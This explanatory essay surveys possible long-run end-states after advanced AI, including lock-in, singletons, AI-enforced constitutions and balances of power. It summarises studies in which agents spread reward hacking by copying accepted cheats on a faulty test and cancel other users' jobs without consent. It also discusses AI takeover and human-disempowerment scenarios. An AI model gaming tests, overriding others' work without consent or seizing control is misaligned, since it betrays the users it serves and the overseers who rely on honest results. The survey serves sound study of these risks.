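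The premises do seem close to platitudes, but the conclusion depends on how much people add to production, which could change. A state that spends 20% of its output on schools and hospitals becomes stronger if healthy, educated people add more than that to production. If machines do nearly all the work, the same spending is a cost that a harsher rival can avoid. *Gradual Disempowerment* also locates the danger in this change.

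Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. He argued that under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete, there can be stable outcomes that preserve citizens' welfare. Two might be a special case because if one state cuts welfare to buy weapons, the other will notice and do the same, leaving both with poorer citizens and no advantage. With fifty states, it is much harder to watch everyone and match each cut. If so, the number of powers matters as well as whether there is more than one, and citizens might fare better with two powers than with fifty. But Patell's model shows only that such outcomes can exist, not that real states would reach them.

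Millidge is more hopeful about competition. He argues that human kindness and friendship evolved under harsh competition because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. Anger helps too, because it leads people to punish cheats. AIs might develop similar values for the same reasons, provided they have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated.

He acknowledges that these conditions could fail. One AI might become far stronger than the rest, or AIs might calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them and so never need a general rule against it. A more basic problem is that cooperation among AIs need not include people. Humans cooperate with each other extremely well and still keep billions of chickens in cages. In the same way, an AI that needed other AIs as partners but had no use for humans could treat those AIs well and humans badly.

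### When cooperation turns many agents into one

Powerful agents might avoid both war and endless competition by bargaining. Assadi follows the usual account of war as a failed bargain, since both sides would avoid the losses of fighting if they could agree beforehand on who would win. Suppose one AI wants art, another wants scientific knowledge, and there are 100 units of resources to divide. Both know the first AI has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 units. Fighting would get the first AI 0.6 × 80 = 48 units on average, and the second 32. Any peaceful split that gives the first AI between 48 and 68 units is better for both.

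Bargains like this fail when each side has private information about its strength or can't trust the other to keep its word. Both problems might become less severe. Assadi suggests that cryptography could let a state prove how strong it is without revealing secrets an enemy could use, and that reliable lie detection could help leaders show they were serious. AIs that could inspect each other's code might make even firmer commitments.

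If the two AIs permanently bound themselves to a 60–40 division and built a single system to carry it out, that system would be a singleton, and its values would be a compromise between art and knowledge. Millidge suggests that AIs might go further and merge into one agent.

The line between close cooperation and a single government is blurred even for humans. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. A sensible test is whether a member can still leave. Until leaving becomes impossible and the terms are fixed, power is divided and the bargain may change whenever one member grows stronger.

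Counting agents is therefore a poor way to count end-states. A 60–40 compromise and a 90–10 compromise would both produce a singleton, but they would fill the universe with different things. The balance of power when the agreement was made would determine which compromise came about.

### Groups of present-day agents

All of this assumes that advanced agents would bargain well. Current ones often do not, even when there is little to fight over. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinating agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. The users shared a limited resource, so they could not all have what they wanted. The results for two Claude models in three of the four settings were:

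| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

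In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Larger teams had more idle agents. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, which suggests that an agent can raise the group's total by interfering with others' jobs.

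The gap depended on what the agents were told. In the clinic, clearer instructions to every agent raised the leaderless Opus 5 team's success to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one once they all knew the priority order. So shared rules can sometimes replace a central authority, at least when somebody outside the group writes them. Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to write them when agents meet by chance. They also designed the scenarios to create conflict, and no agent could gain lasting power over another.

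Agents on the same side can also fail as a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warned that agents trained to behave well individually can still act badly together, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program couldn't catch 95% of cases and stay within budget, so the agents had to trade safety against cost. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

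With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore did little to predict how a team of its copies would behave on another.

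Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, where each team member leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was much weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification plus one agent responsible for the whole system's safety. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the right one, so any more cost-conscious choice counted as a failure.

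When responsibility is diffused, agents neglect to stop harm. They can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, 34% of agents still cheated.

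Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. These findings weaken the hope that many AIs would automatically keep each other honest.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, Vaid usually planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Cheating also did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

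## What could keep a civilisation in one state for good?

Whether one agent holds power or many share it, the arrangement is an end-state only if it lasts. No political order has lasted very long so far. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" collapsed after 12 years. The Aztec empire fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies after about a century. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that this record is weak evidence about the future, because AGI could remove most of the causes of past change.

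Death is one cause of change. Rulers die and their successors want different things, which the economist Bryan Caplan considers by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Voters die too, and children never inherit their parents' values exactly. AI systems don't age, and their makers could choose their values. Medicine might stop people ageing as well. But death may matter less to regimes than this suggests. The researcher Anders Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

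Many regimes have fallen because their own soldiers or police refused to defend them, and loyal AIs in those jobs would not refuse. New technology has also changed values by changing which societies did well and which ideas could spread. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when nothing important remains to invent.

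Outside rivals are harder to remove. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky thinks technology could greatly reduce the other causes of change but might leave competition between societies in place. This competition could fade if one power came to dominate, if the main powers made an enforceable agreement to leave each other alone, or if territory became much easier to defend than to attack.

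### What counts as lock-in

As Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in, the long-run outcome for some feature of the world is notably uncertain before it happens. Afterwards, far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. These are roughly the probabilities that someone would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction would count as lock-in, and so would sending independent groups of settlers in many directions, if that made a single government permanently impossible.

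On this definition, a state can be locked in even if change is possible. A dictator who could free everyone tomorrow, but never will, has locked in the dictatorship. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks the term "lock-in" obscures such cases because it suggests a state that society cannot escape. The term also suggests that nothing changes. But if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, which country won could make a permanent difference, even though the winner's government might change a great deal over the next million years. And since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable", there is no sharp line between lock-in and the ordinary influence of the past.

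He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", which covers effects that could easily not have happened, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good we should expect the future to be.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, which gives a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100², or 2,500. A fall of a third takes it to about 1,667, which is the variance if one outcome, good or bad, becomes about 79% likely. In this simplified example, the century would make one outcome much more likely but far from certain. The estimate is a personal judgement, and someone who doubts that AGI will arrive soon would expect a much smaller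 fall.

### An AI-enforced constitution

Suppose a dominant coalition of countries wants one constitution to govern the world for ever, and the constitution guarantees free elections. The text alone won't settle every dispute, such as whether each copy gets a vote if a woman makes a million digital copies of herself. The drafters could train an AI on the text, discuss thousands of difficult cases with it, and store it along with the document. Later generations could then ask the AI about almost anything, whereas we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about genetic engineering. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution.

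The coalition would then give the AI power to enforce the constitution, perhaps by building every military and police robot to obey the AI's rulings. This requires an AI that has the constitution as its goal. Finnveden and colleagues think this is an easier alignment problem than the one AI companies face, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant coalition could ban competing systems and test for as long as it liked. If nobody solves even this easier problem, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so politics would probably not carry on as before.

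Next come the copies. Computers can correct small errors by storing each piece of data several times and following the majority. To guard against fires and earthquakes, the coalition could keep the whole AI at n separate sites. If each site has a chance q of destruction in any month, and builders replace a lost site before the next month begins, the chance of losing every copy at some point in m months is about

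$$m \times q^n$$

If each of six sites has a 1% risk of failing in any month, the chance that all six fail in the same month is about 1 in 80,000 over a million years and about 1.2% over a billion years. Adding two more sites cuts the billion-year risk to roughly 1 in 800,000. The formula assumes that the sites fail independently, so the remaining danger is a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack.

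Natural disasters of that size are rare. If an asteroid or eruption darkened the sky, an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until it cleared. The civilisation would have to spread beyond Earth within a billion years or two, before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

The coalition would need to watch its human opponents. Finnveden and colleagues roughly estimate that in 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost $10 an hour. At that price, a full-time AI guard for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world produced. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year. The coalition could probably manage with much less surveillance, since it mainly has to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed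 parts of space.

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and outside disruption are solid, but they are less sure about alignment and drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could ban almost all change. Leaving alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. These claims are about what is possible, and many people may not want such stability.

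### Making power last

MacAskill describes several ways a civilisation could stay in one state without a written constitution. For example, a ruler who never died could stay in office. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

A permanent dictatorship could also design its citizens to love it, and would then have little need to spy on them. C. S. Lewis had a similar worry in 1943. *C.S. Lewis on Value Lock-In* recounts that he wrote that humanity's power over nature turns out to be the power of some people over others. Designing beings could also freeze values in a democracy, if parents and companies all made the next generation agree with them.

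People may even lock in their own beliefs. Someone who could edit her own mind might give herself unshakeable faith in a religion and a wish never to lose it. She would then have no motive to undo the edit, whatever evidence turned up later. If she also lived for ever and held power, that one choice could affect everyone else for a very long time.

If defence is much easier than attack, a division of power can become permanent. If nobody can conquer a settled star system, whoever gets there first keeps it. A "finders keepers" rule would favour the groups with the best rockets when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Some systems could later change hands through trade, but the first allocation would still shape the final distribution.

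These arrangements don't have to be permanent from the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government secures ten years in power, uses them to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. Ten such steps add up to more than 10,000 years. Whether this works depends on how the risk of failure changes from step to step. If each step has a 10% chance of failing, the government has a 35% chance of completing ten of them. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each step, the government has about an 81% chance of never failing.

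Values might also get stuck without anyone planning it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose AI assistants learn their values from the past and pull them back towards those values. For one person, the equations are

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V - M)$$

V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would best suit current conditions. The assistant pulls with strength α and updates its model at rate λ, while the person learns from experience at rate w. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person's values end up trailing behind by

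$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v$$

With the study's default rates for everything except α, the gap is 0.04 without an assistant, 0.08 when α is 0.1, and 0.24 when α is 0.5.

In one simulation with α at 0.5, a sudden shock left people with badly outdated values for the remaining 120 steps, and they kept using equally outdated assistants. Tomašev and colleagues describe this population as trapped, but at the default rates their equations imply a slow recovery that closes half of the remaining gap about every 90 steps. In this model, the assistants delay change and would stop it only if people no longer learned from experience at all.

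### Can a copied goal drift?

Perfect copying preserves an AI's data, but an AI that governs a changing world has to learn, and learning could change its goals. Human values seem to be spread through many habits and intuitions, and an AI's may be too. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik adds that a society's goals may emerge from many agents with conflicting aims, which leaves no single file to protect. Digital minds are also easier to edit than brains, so values might change faster after AGI than before it.

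Self-improvement makes the problem worse. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which can't prove its changes correct is "guaranteed to go wrong in a billion sequential self-modifications". For an AI to have a 99% chance of making a billion changes without going wrong, the risk in each change would have to be about 1 in 100 billion. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports proofs that idealised agents keep their goals under certain conditions, but says it is an open question whether real systems would keep theirs through long sequences of updates.

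Yudkowsky's calculation assumes that nobody repairs errors. The constitution's guardians could regularly reload the original AI and have it examine its more experienced successors. For a hard case, such as the voting rights of digital copies, they could start many fresh copies of the original AI, give each one the arguments in a different order, and check whether they agree.

Experiments with current agents suggest that resets help. In Vaid's study of cheating, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat. But a fresh agent can still pick up drift from an earlier agent's record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were told to maximise a fund's profits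 while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. Nearly all the models kept to their goal for 30 steps. When they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, several continued in its direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

Both of those experiments left the models' weights unchanged. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that aligned models can become misaligned when they train repeatedly on their own safe outputs, and that the misalignment builds up over successive rounds. Reloading the original model would undo this but also discard whatever the model had learned, so a civilisation that wants to keep improving its AI can't rely on resets alone.

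Shared mistakes are a more serious difficulty. The majority of 101 copies will almost never be wrong if each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case. But if a clever, mistaken argument exploits a flaw in the original, all 101 may accept it, and the original won't notice the mistake either. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AIs away from troublesome arguments, and in the extreme halt philosophy. That might work for a society willing to stagnate. A society that wants both progress and fixed values needs a checker that doesn't share the flaw, and nobody has shown how to build a checker that would work for a million years.

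Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that immortality has never produced stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change, and software "rots" although it never ages. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because no nation can restore its founders from a saved copy, and much software fails when the systems around it change, which a world government could control. Hanson's stronger objection is that this kind of lock-in needs a power that has already taken over, and he doubts that any AI will pull ahead fast enough to do so.

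### Settlements that cannot phone home

Even a secure world government would lose touch with distant colonies. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that an "interstellar Napoleon" could not rule farther than light travels in a lifetime. On larger scales, the expansion of the universe cuts off contact completely. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) calculates that if a civilisation spreads between galaxies at more than about 26% of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it finally occupies will never reach home.

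Colonies run by copies of one AI wouldn't need orders from home, and a rule fixed before departure could settle disputes between them. But this only works if there is a way to stop their values drifting, since nobody at home could send a correction. If one colony in a million drifted anyway, a billion colonies would include 1,000 with new values. Those 1,000 would stay a tiny minority if star systems are easy to defend, but their share could grow if the new values favour faster expansion into empty space.

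Aliens could overturn any regime, since they might be stronger than we are when we meet. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. A regime may therefore not last forever, but one that lasted until then would easily count as an end-state.

### A civilisation that never settles

So far the argument has been that lasting stability is possible. To conclude that it is likely, one needs a reason why civilisations would end up in it. Tomasik compares a drifting civilisation to a golf ball that rolls around until it drops into a hole. If there is a fixed chance s each year of entering a stable state, the chance of having entered one within n years is

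$$1 - (1-s)^n$$

At 1 in 10,000 a year, that comes to 63% after 10,000 years and more than 99.99% after 100,000.

But the yearly chance of lock-in might not stay fixed. People might get better at preventing it, for example, after seeing a few attempts fail. If the chance starts at 1 in 10,000 a year but halves every century, the total never rises above about 2%, however long civilisation lasts. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if stable states became permanently unlikely, that would be a kind of stability too. Karnofsky likewise imagines a world that stays free and unpredictable because people take deliberate measures to keep it so. Hanson warns that any central power strong enough to regulate competition between values could end up fixing those values in place.

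Life has kept changing for billions of years without arriving at a final set of species, which is a reason to doubt that everything about a civilisation would settle. But evolution has no agent trying to stop it, and it depends on copying errors that digital systems can almost eliminate. Some features of life also became fixed very early, such as the genetic code that nearly all known life shares. A civilisation might similarly fix its basic law or its division of the stars while its art, language and much of its politics went on changing.

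A civilisation might also rise and collapse repeatedly. That cycle would itself be an end-state if every recovery led back to much the same kind of society, but the long-run outcome would remain open if each collapse gave new groups and values a chance to win.

The golf-ball argument also assumes that a civilisation never leaves a stable state once it enters one. Suppose a civilisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of entering a stable state and, once inside, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of leaving. In the long run it will spend about 99% of its time in stable states, but each will last only about a million years on average. Over a billion years it could pass through nearly a thousand of them, with different rulers or values each time.

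## Which distinct end-states are plausible?

A civilisation able to stay in one state for a million years could, in principle, do so in many different states. To list them systematically, Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Chaos theory, attractors and longtermism*, describes the condition of the world with three quantities:

- p lists the share of power that each value system holds, so its entries add up to 1.
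- c measures how far those value systems cooperate. At 0 everyone acts purely in self-interest, and at 1 everyone pursues a perfect compromise.
- a is technological capability, from 0 for none to 1 for technological maturity, much like x in the toy model.

The world then changes step by step:

$$s(t+1) = s(t) + f(s(t)), \qquad s = (p, c, a)$$

Here f is a rule that gives the change in the state during one step. Suppose lovers of art hold 60% of the power and lovers of knowledge hold 40%, with c at 0.5 and a at 0.8. If the rule adds 0.01 to a and changes nothing else, a will be 0.81 at the next step. A state that the rule leaves unchanged is a fixed point. Nobody knows the real f, so we can use the model to list possible fixed points but not to predict which one the world will reach.

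If a is 0, civilisation is extinct, and p and c no longer matter. Any other level of technology can go with any division of power, which gives six more kinds of fixed point (the examples are invented):

| Who holds power | Technology stops partway (a between 0 and 1) | Technological maturity (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One value system | A world government that has banned further research | One AI that spreads its goal across the galaxy |
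| Several, cooperating fully (c = 1) | Nations that all keep a permanent treaty against new weapons | AIs that have merged their aims into a compromise |
| Several, cooperating partly or not at all (c < 1) | Rival states that can no longer afford new inventions | Armed star systems that leave each other alone |

Baumann considers full cooperation equivalent in many ways to a singleton with compromise values. If so, the middle row merges with the top one, leaving five kinds of end-state instead of seven.

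He thinks civilisation could plausibly get stuck partway, depending on how hard innovation becomes and who has an incentive to pursue it. AI has not stalled so far. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a "Plateau" scenario in which the models of 2026 still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks, but that did not happen. A plateau could still come much later, or people could choose one.

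The world might also never reach a stable end-state. Values could swing back and forth forever, which Baumann finds more plausible than technology doing so. Change could also keep slowing down without ever stopping. If the amount of change in year t is proportional to 1/t, the years from 1,000 to 10,000 bring about as much change as the years from 100 to 1,000. Each century would bring less change than the one before, so society would appear to be settling even though it never would.

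A further difficulty is that history has only one starting point, and it may not lie in any attractor's basin.

### Who is in charge

If a misaligned AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, then in Baumann's model one value system holds all the power and a is 1. A human government with the same values would have the same description. To tell the two apart, we also need to know whether any humans are alive and whether they can still change what happens.

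In *Stages of Survival*, the blogger Zvi divides outcomes mainly by who is in control. He argues that there are five possibilities: the world permanently lacks AGI; humans keep control of AGIs and avoid catastrophe; humans keep control and cause a catastrophe; AGIs take control without a catastrophe; or AGIs take control and cause one. Two people who expect the same future can still give very different estimates of the chance of doom, because they may disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Some would count a comfortable life under AI rule as one because humans had lost control, and others would not.

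Adding control to Baumann's three quantities gives seven candidate end-states worth examining. For each, we can ask how a civilisation would enter it, what would keep the civilisation there and what could end that state.

### Extinction, with and without successors

Humans would leave no successors if a disaster killed the last of them before any AI could keep itself running. The disaster could be an attack by an AI whose power stations then failed. This end-state would persist without anything maintaining it. Another intelligent species might evolve while Earth remains habitable, but it would start a new civilisation. This end-state is hard to reach because most disasters would spare some remote group of people.

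Baumann mentions an argument that extinction is nearly inevitable if civilisation drifts for long enough, because a dangerous combination of values and technology will eventually arise. He adds that the argument is very abstract, and that the risk could fall even while the drift continues.

Humans could also die out and leave an AI civilisation behind. *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In "Conquerors", AI gets rid of people because it sees them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. In "Descendants", AI replaces people gently, and they come to regard it as a worthy child. Both scenarios end with no humans, but they might lead to different AI civilisations, since only the AI in "Descendants" cared how people felt.

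The AI could then use multiple copies and error correction to keep its goals fixed for a very long time, although drift, a war between AIs or an encounter with aliens could still change them. Human extinction might be less permanent in this case than on an empty planet, because machines that kept records of human DNA could grow people again if they had a reason to.

### Humans alive but powerless

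People could survive but lose control, either by gradually handing over work and decisions to AI or because an AI seizes control and leaves them alive. In Tegmark's "Zookeeper" version, an all-powerful AI keeps some people around, and they lament their fate.

Whether this state can last depends on why the AIs tolerate people. Zvi argues that if AIs compete with one another, we need an explanation for why none of them takes the resources that humans live on. Comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, is a possible explanation, but it doesn't guarantee people a living. If a farmer lives on the $20 a day he earns from a field, and an AI could earn $2,000 a day by covering it with solar panels, the AI can outbid him for the land.

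AIs might also respect property rights, or keep people because they find them interesting, as Elon Musk has suggested. Zvi doubts that such arrangements would survive long competition, because any AI that spent resources on people would be at a disadvantage, and its concern for them would have to persist through many rapid changes.

A single AI with no rivals could keep humans alive while giving up almost nothing. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so the AI could leave people that share and capture the rest. Even a slight preference for keeping humans alive would be enough, but an AI without one would have no reason to give up even that share. With several competing AIs, powerless humans seem likely to survive only temporarily before going extinct, but under one AI with stable goals they could last as long as the AI did.

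### Rule by a human group

If the dominance doctrine is right, the winner of a race to superintelligence could rule everyone else, whether it is a state, a company or a few people with a hidden backdoor. At the other extreme, almost everyone could share power if voters controlled the AI through institutions that worked.

Obedient AI soldiers and officials would keep the arrangement in place. This requires the AI to stay under control, and whether it would is the main disagreement between believers in the dominance doctrine and people who expect extinction. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that wins the race may not remain internally stable. Its officials might fight over who gives the AI its orders, since that person would hold nearly all the power.

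The rulers might also lose power without a fight if they came to approve everything the AI advised. They would still rule in name, but the actual end-state would be powerless humans or a benevolent AI, depending on the AI's goals.

### A benevolent AI

Here an AI has the final say and uses it well. Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator" runs society openly, and most people approve. His "Protector God" hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it intervenes only in ways that leave them feeling in control. Aaronson and Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* describes a similar world, "Singularia", in which AIs resemble an alien civilisation but treat people as benevolent gods would.

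People might enter this state deliberately, by building an AI they trusted and giving it power, or by luck. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* (Herrington, 2025) lists twelve outcomes, including a takeover that happens to turn out well for humans. Herrington thinks this would most likely happen through an AI that mostly imitates people and ends up with the personality of an odd but kindly dictator.

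Stable goals and a lack of rivals would keep an AI in control whether it was benevolent or cruel. So the technology that makes a good outcome last would make mistakes last too. The bottom entry on Herrington's list is a world in which engineers train an AI to serve human values but accidentally reverse a minus sign, so that it maximises what people most hate. He considers this extremely improbable. Smaller errors seem much more likely, such as an AI that protects people's health and safety but ignores their privacy.

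Humans under a benevolent AI may be just as powerless as those in Tegmark's zoo. If they could dismiss or overrule the AI, the arrangement is a form of human rule; otherwise it counts as permanent disempowerment, however happy everyone is.

### A lasting balance of powers

Power stays divided if rivals narrow the leader's advantage, or if defence is strong enough to prevent conquest. The powers might be states, AIs or alliances of both. In Tegmark's "Libertarian Utopia", for example, humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live together peacefully because they respect property rights.

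*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful proposals, identifies conditions under which powerful agents might prefer peace. One is that AI makes everyone very rich. Another is that returns diminish, so the second half of the universe's resources is worth less to an agent than the first.

Suppose an agent holds 50 of the world's 100 units of resources and has a 60% chance of winning the rest in a war. If it loses, it will have nothing. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, war is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 and peace is worth 50, so it attacks. If it values them by their square root, war is worth 0.6 × √100 = 6 and peace is worth √50, or about 7.1, so it doesn't attack. Two agents of the second kind could coexist for a very long time, but an agent of the first kind would attack as soon as it thought the odds favoured it. The paperclip-maker is the more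 dangerous kind, because it values the billionth paperclip as much as the first.

Other proposals guarantee people a right to leave, so that nobody is forced to live in someone else's utopia. But somebody has to enforce that right against very powerful agents, and *Mapping Positive Visions* points out that nobody could leave the enforcer's jurisdiction. A balance that depended on such an enforcer would already contain something like a singleton. Leaving also becomes harder to define when the nearest alternative is many light years away and may have changed completely by the time the traveller arrives.

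A balance of power among humans could turn into a balance of power among AIs. Zvi argues that if many people have their own AGIs, some will deliberately set them free, and ordinary penalties won't deter all of them. If 100 million people had an AGI and one in a million freed it, there would be 100 uncontrolled AGIs. People could then try to tax the free AGIs or restrict what they could own, to stop their share of power from growing. Zvi thinks this would take very strong international coordination and highly intrusive government. He finds it easier to imagine a stable world in which a few groups keep tight control of all AGIs, provided those groups can align them.

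### Agreeing not to build superintelligence

Humanity could decide to stop short of superintelligence and stay there, which in Baumann's terms would keep *a* below 1.

Whether governments would choose this depends heavily on how dangerous they think the technology is. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race for AGI as a series of games and finds that shared risks could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. As an invented example, suppose two countries can each build superintelligence. A country that builds it alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10, while if both build it, the gains cancel out. Each project also adds a chance q of a disaster in which each country loses 200.

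If the rival abstains, building is worth 10 − 200q, compared with 0 for abstaining. If the rival builds, building is worth about −400q, compared with −10 − 200q for abstaining. In both cases, abstaining is better when q is above 5%. At 4%, both countries build and each expects to lose 16, though neither would lose anything if both abstained. They therefore need an agreement that each can check the other is keeping when q is below 5%, but above 5% they would abstain without one if both believed that q was that high.

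Abstention would also have a large economic cost. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares futures with assistive and autonomous AI, and estimates that forgoing autonomous AI until 2045 would cost an average of 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. That could still be worth paying, since even someone who valued civilisation's survival at only 50 years of output would pay that much to remove a 2.4% to 5.6% risk of its loss. But the cost would keep growing after 2045, and a permanent ban would have to stay in force through every generation, even under leaders who thought it had become too expensive.

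Making an agreement permanent is the hardest part, because one successful violation could end it for good. An agreement with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a millennium. To have at least even odds of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk below about 1 in 1.4 million. Cheaper computing and better algorithms would tend to raise the risk over time. Zvi similarly argues that a world with models that somebody could turn into an AGI with some further work is highly unstable, because the remaining step keeps getting easier.

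Tegmark's list contains stronger ways of enforcing a ban. In "1984", a surveillance state outlaws certain research, and in "Reversion", people return to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligent AI prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes as little as it can. A gatekeeper might enforce the ban for millions of years, but people would have to build and trust one superintelligence to avoid the rest. A ban that lasts long enough to be an end-state would probably need an enforcer close to a singleton. A treaty between independent governments is better seen as a way to delay superintelligence by decades or perhaps centuries.

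### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China discussed AI risk at two summits in the autumn of 2026, but neither has agreed to stop before building superintelligence. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that President Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September while President Trump resisted curbs. On 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

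The American name for these talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and quotes the Chinese government's statement, which calls the talks an "AI Dialogue". So the name doesn't show that either government has taken a position on AI far beyond human ability.

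On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

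Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

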